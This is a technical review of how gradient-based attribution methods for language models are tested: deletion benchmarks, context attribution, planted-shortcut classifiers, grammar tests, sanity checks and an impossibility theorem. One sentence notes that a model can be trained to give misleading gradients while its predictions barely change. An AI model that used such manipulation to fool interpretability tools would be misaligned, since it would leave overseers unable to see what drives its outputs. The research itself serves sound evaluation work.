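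The way Mistral redirects its attention seems to be involved. Huang and Chan repeated the soft tests with each model's attention weights frozen at their values for the intact prompt, so that removing a token took away its content but did not change where the heads attended. On WikiBio with Mistral, Input×Gradient's comprehensiveness rose from 0.482 to 0.611, while the random score fell from 0.615 to 0.485. Over all five datasets, saliency (0.644) and Input×Gradient (0.611) both exceeded random (0.602). These results are consistent with gradients estimating the effect of a token's content better than its effect on attention, which a saturated softmax can hide. But this can't be a general explanation, because Liu and colleagues found a large advantage without freezing the attention weights.

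### Gradients as a baseline for context attribution

A random baseline is a low standard, so comparing gradient methods with methods that remove text is more useful. Research on context attribution makes this comparison. Context attribution aims to find the parts of a supplied text that led the model to write a particular statement, whether or not those parts support it.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random subsets of sentences from the context and records the probability of the original statement each time. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)) and fits a linear equation with one weight per sentence, using a procedure that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores. This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

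They evaluated the scores in two ways. One was the fall in the statement's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other, called the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. They added up the scores of the sentences left after each removal, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities. Saliency is at a disadvantage on the second measure because a norm is never negative, so it can't indicate that a sentence makes the statement less likely.

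The gradient baseline was the L1 norm of the gradient of the statement's log-probability. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat this baseline on both measures for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. An appendix also tests the L2 norm and gradient times input, and ContextCite beat both.

Summing gradient norms over a sentence favours long sentences, which might have hurt the gradient's results. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), suggests that this is not the main problem, because the L1 gradient was also outperformed when each token had its own score. The paper's method, AT2, scores a token by a weighted sum of the attention it receives, with one weight per attention head. It learns these weights from the effects of actually removing parts of the input. AT2 consistently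 outperformed the gradient on answers based on a context and on answers based on a model's own written reasoning.

AT2 also took less time per explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was more than eight times as fast as one backward pass. But unlike the gradient, AT2 has to be trained, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, so it suits people who explain many responses from one model.

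*AttriBoT* (2024) measures how closely faster methods reproduce the results of exact removal. For Llama 3.1 70B, it identifies the few sentences or paragraphs of the context whose individual removal has an unusually large effect, then checks how highly other methods rank them. Running the removals on a smaller model from the same family worked surprisingly well. On one dataset, the effects for a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88 with those for the 70-billion-parameter model. With such shortcuts, removal gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than the gradient norm on all three datasets.

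All three papers define influence by removal and also test it by removal, which favors methods that learn from removals. None of them lists a random ranking among its baselines, so they show that gradients do worse than the alternatives but not how much information gradients carry. These results are still a good reason to remove sentences and measure the effect when the goal is to find sentences whose absence would change a response.

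### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deletion tests may give a model text unlike anything in its training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that this problem is worse for models trained only to predict the next token than for models such as BERT, which are trained on text with masked words.

They measured the problem on film-review sentences with two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned to classify the reviews and one trained to follow instructions in general. They called a damaged sentence abnormal if the model found it less likely than 99% of intact sentences, so about 1% of intact sentences would also count. For the instruction-following model, the percentages of abnormal sentences after replacing 10% to 50% of the tokens were:

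| What happens to the top tokens | Ranked by saliency | Ranked by zeroing each token | Ranked by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewritten by an editor model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

KernelSHAP fits a linear equation to the effects of random changes, much as ContextCite does. In the first row, plain deletion produced four times as many abnormal sentences with KernelSHAP's ranking as with saliency's. That could explain part of any difference between their test scores, so using the same replacement for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

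Fine-tuning for the task largely removes the problem. For the fine-tuned Gemma, no form of damage made more than 2.3% of sentences abnormal. But fine-tuning a model to tolerate the test changes it, so the attribution then explains the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

Another remedy is to keep the input closer to natural text after deletion. ContextCite removes whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text. Soft deletion was also meant to help, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural text. AT2 hides tokens from attention, which made most sentences abnormal for the instruction-following Gemma.

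Researchers can also change what replaces the deleted tokens and check whether the result holds. Liu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with padding embeddings instead of zeros. On the Llama and Qwen models, Input×Gradient's figures were still 3.4 to 4.9 times the random ones. On Gemma 3 1B, most of the advantage disappeared. With padding embeddings, Input×Gradient scored −0.80 on LAMBADA and random scored −0.63, compared with −1.56 and −0.42 with zeros. The attribution scores were the same in both tests, so much of the original gap must have depended on how this model reacts to zero vectors.

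Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own solution is to rewrite the important tokens instead of removing them. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. The test masks the top 10% of tokens and asks the editor to fill the gaps in a way that favours the classifier's second choice. If the classifier keeps its original label, the test masks another 10%, and so on up to 50%. A good attribution method should need fewer changes. Averaged over three editors, the percentage of tokens masked was:

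| Classifier and dataset | Random | Saliency (L1) | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, SST-2 film reviews | 45.0 | 33.5 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuned, IMDb film reviews | 43.2 | 30.6 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuned, AG-News topics | 44.7 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Instruction-following, SST-2 | 44.6 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Instruction-following, IMDb | 45.8 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Instruction-following, AG-News | 43.1 | 44.5 | 43.4 |

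Both methods used the contrast between the two labels. With the fine-tuned classifier, saliency beat input×gradient on film reviews and was well ahead of random. With the instruction-following model, which is closer to how people use language models now, neither method beat random by more than about four points, and neither beat it at all on news topics. The gradient methods' weak results on the soft tests therefore don't go away when the inputs are more natural.

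The three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods for both classifiers. For the instruction-following model, rankings based on deleting, masking or hiding tokens agreed poorly with one another and with the editors' rankings. This is good evidence that unnatural inputs can change which method ranks first.

Rewriting also has problems. The editor may change the label by exploiting a quirk of the classifier, and the test measures the effect of replacing words rather than removing them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and left translation and question answering for future work. Long generated answers would be harder to test because they have no obvious second label for the editor to target.

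## Tests with a known answer and checks on the maps themselves

Researchers use deletion tests to infer what a model depended on from how its output changes when the text is damaged. They can avoid damaging the text by training a model to depend on words they choose, then checking whether an attribution method ranks those words first.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers. They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, and enlarged each by 20% with examples in which invented tokens determined the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

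- **One token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two kinds, they also scattered single shortcut tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so one token alone was not a reliable signal. The models trained with shortcuts scored at least 99.7% on test examples whose labels followed the shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the higher scores must have come from the planted tokens.

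The test measures what share of the planted tokens appear at the top of the ranking (the top one or top two, depending on the shortcut). Bastings and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Averaged over the three datasets, the shares were:

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
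|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mean of signed slopes | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Integrated Gradients here explains the logit and uses a mask token for BERT or an unknown-word token for the LSTM as its reference. LIME masks random sets of words, here 3,000 times per text, and fits a linear equation to the results.

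The first two rows use the same gradients. On BERT, taking their norm finds nearly every planted token, while averaging their signed values misses more than half. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues think the signed mean also explains why another team found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time.

Input×Gradient did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. This may be partly because BERT normalizes its embeddings immediately, which can leave every dot product close to zero. If so, shrinking the embeddings towards zero would rescale the gradients without changing the ranking, so Integrated Gradients with a zero reference would rank the tokens as Input×Gradient does. The two methods' scores on BERT matched to two decimal places in all nine experiments, but Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation.

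A second measure is how far down the ranking one has to read to find all the planted tokens. For the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews, the average was 2 tokens with saliency on BERT. With Input×Gradient it was 214 on BERT and 212 on the LSTM, compared with 161 for a random order. Doing that much worse than random suggests that one of the two tokens often had a strongly negative score, which puts it at the bottom of a signed ranking. Sorting by absolute value might have moved it up.

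These results are a best case in some ways. The planted tokens appeared nowhere in the original data and fully determined the label, whereas the evidence a real model uses is often spread over many ordinary words. The figures also come from one training run per model, and the models are classifiers from 2021.

Pan et al. and Liang et al. ran related tests on generative models in 2026, with the relevant facts hidden in filler text, but neither study included gradient saliency or Input×Gradient. They also didn't train the models to rely on the hidden facts, so the right answer in these tests is the location of the necessary information, which may differ from what the model used.

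### Grammatical cues

Grammar provides a weaker kind of known answer. When a language model predicts a plural verb, the plural nouns before it should count in favour of that prediction and the singular ones against. Ding and Koehn turned this into a test in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). They call nouns that match the correct verb's number cues, and the other nouns attractors. An attribution passes if the highest-scored noun is a cue when the model predicts the correct verb form, or an attractor when it predicts the wrong one. They built similar tests for the gender of pronouns.

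The next word depends on more than grammar. "Vote" may follow "At the polling station people" because of "people" or "polling station". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with a small one trained to predict only the grammatical category, such as plural, and computed gradients from that prediction.

The table shows the share of tests passed, where random scores would pass about half. SmoothGrad here is the smoothed variant of Input×Gradient.

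| Model and method | Number, news text | Number, templates | Gender, documents | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, gradient norm | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Input×Gradient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
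| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

This is nearly the reverse of the shortcut results. Input×Gradient beats the norm on three of four datasets with the transformer and loses on all four with the LSTM. Part of the difference may come from the test, which requires negative scores for attractors, because a norm can't be negative. But that would hurt the norm on both models, so it doesn't explain the LSTM results. Neither study is a sound basis for concluding that one method suits transformers and the other suits LSTMs.

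SmoothGrad's strong results in Ding and Koehn's tests, where the largest model had 247 million parameters, also contrast with its poor results on larger models in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Ding and Koehn varied the depth and width of smaller transformers and found no clear pattern in how well the methods did, so they recommend testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

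An attribution can also pass the grammar test for a doubtful reason. In one sentence beginning "The fact that this happened", a smaller transformer correctly chose a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a later singular noun that was not the subject. That noun counts as a cue, so the attribution passes. The model may have used the wrong noun and been right by luck, or all three methods may have been wrong.

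Two further tests required no assumption about which word should matter. One replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", and correlated the scores before and after. For Input×Gradient on the transformer, the correlation was about 0.37 on the number templates and 0.55 on the gender templates, compared with roughly 0.6 and 0.76 for SmoothGrad.

The other test compared the 16-layer transformer's maps with those of a 4-layer transformer trained to imitate it. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.29 for Input×Gradient and 0.57 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad. This result is harder to interpret because the smaller model may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case its maps should differ.

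### Randomizing the model

A map that explains a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and comparing the maps at each stage. It also included tests on networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can memorize but cannot learn anything general from.

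The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

Input×Gradient gave a mixed result. In a map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But when the scores kept their signs, their rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

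This happens because the score depends on the input as well as the gradient. Suppose the gradients at A and B in the toy model are pure noise, with independent, normally distributed entries that all have the same spread. The spread of a token's Input×Gradient score is then proportional to the length of its embedding, which is 2.24 for A and 1.41 for B. A would have the larger absolute score about 64% of the time, although the gradients contain no information about either token. In a real vocabulary, tokens with long embeddings would have the same advantage.

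For text, the unsigned versions of Input×Gradient, such as Inseq's default, are therefore the most worrying, since they keep the magnitude, which survived randomization, and drop the sign, which didn't. But Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models. Anyone testing a language model would also have to decide whether to randomize the embedding table, because it is part of the model's weights and also provides the input that the method multiplies by.

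*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the data. On specially built tasks where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. Passing also proves little. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did.

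### Shifting the input

The opposite check changes something that should make no difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant vector m to every input of a network and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it:

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every later value in the network stays the same, and so does the gradient. Input×Gradient changes, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input:

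(e_i + m) · g_i = e_i · g_i + m · g_i

They confirmed this on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The two networks' gradient maps were identical, but their Input×Gradient maps were not.

In the toy model, a shift of (−2, 0) took A's score to 0. A shift of (−4, 2) reverses the map, changing A's score from +2 to −2 and B's from −2 to +2. A 100-token prompt with 4,096 entries per embedding gives 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so an engineer could usually find a shift that gives each token in that prompt any chosen score. Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit.

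The problem can also arise in a model that nobody has tampered with. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Adding the same vector m to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves all of GPT-2's output probabilities unchanged, but it alters any Input×Gradient score that uses the token embedding alone. Nothing in particular about training favors one split over another.

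Choosing a suitable reference solves this for text. If r_i is the embedding of a real token, shifting the whole embedding table moves e_i and r_i together, so (e_i − r_i) · g_i stays the same. In the image experiments, a uniform shift also left Integrated Gradients unchanged when the reference was a black image, because the darkest pixel value shifted too. The attributions did change when the shift was a chequered pattern, because a uniformly black reference could not shift by the same pattern.

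Saliency passes this check, but developers can still train a model to give misleading gradients while barely changing its predictions.

### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any word under L2 saliency, the lowest under Input×Gradient and LIME, and a middling one under Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not tell from these four maps whether it did. Ferrando and colleagues list such disagreement among the known limitations of input attribution and cite several studies that found it.

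Some disagreement between saliency and Input×Gradient maps is legitimate, because saliency measures sensitivity and Input×Gradient estimates contribution. Averaging the two maps would have no clear meaning. Disagreement is more worrying between methods that estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of removing a token, because at least one of them is wrong. Removing the token can show which.

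Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, especially when the methods are related. On BERT, Input×Gradient and zero-reference Integrated Gradients had the same success rate, only 29%, for single tokens in short film reviews.

### The impossibility theorem

These tests concern particular methods and models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who has one feature's attribution score and wants to know how a small change in that feature would affect the model's behavior, for example whether raising it would raise the output.

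The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference must lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this second condition.

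Suppose the user applies some rule to the score in order to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognizing a rising model, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognizing a falling one. Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the score and guessed "falling" with probability 0.3 would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which is exactly the limit. No rule based on the score can guarantee better results than this guessing.

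The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score. With one feature at x = 2 and a reference of 0, the first model could be f₁(x) = x/2, and the second, f₂, could rise from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then fall with a slope of −1. Both functions are 0 at the reference and 1 at x = 2.

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
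| Slope at x = 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient | 1 | −2 |

A user cannot tell from a score of 1 whether raising x would help. With more features, the same construction works for each one because of linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, such as all the entries of an embedding.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that these scores are usually wrong. But the problem also occurs outside contrived models. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

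The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly separate models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not, if the change is small enough. The theorem does not cover Input×Gradient either, since its scores generally do not sum to the difference from the reference. In the table, Input×Gradient separates f₁ from f₂. It is complete for ReLU networks without biases, but the output of these networks must scale with the input, so they are too restricted a class to meet the richness condition.

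Falling outside the theorem is only a technical exemption, though, and gives no positive reason to trust a method's scores. For a token, the dot product adds up thousands of slopes, each multiplied by its embedding entry, and no one can recover the separate slopes from the total. Input×Gradient also gives 0 to a saturated input whose removal would change the output. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients also falls outside the theorem on a mixture-of-experts model, because jumps in routing break completeness.

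Experiments on eight small datasets suggest how useful the local guarantee is in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. A single slope evidently could not describe those networks over changes of 10%, and the results were similar for changes as small as 1%. They did not test language models.

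### Tested for a stated question

Under the theorem, a method can still be useful for other questions. The score of 1 for f₂ is exactly how far the output would fall if x went to zero, though it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes in x. According to Nguyen, a test should therefore change only the features eligible for a score and measure the same target score that the attribution explained. By that standard, the mixture-of-experts rankings were informative despite their large completeness errors.

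Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend starting from a precise question, but they add that it is often possible to answer it without attribution, by running the model on changed inputs. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ after n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect of a single feature about 92% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together, reaching an estimated 20,000 for ten features at once. Testing the removal of one token from a prompt takes only one extra run, and a gradient map can help choose which token to try first.
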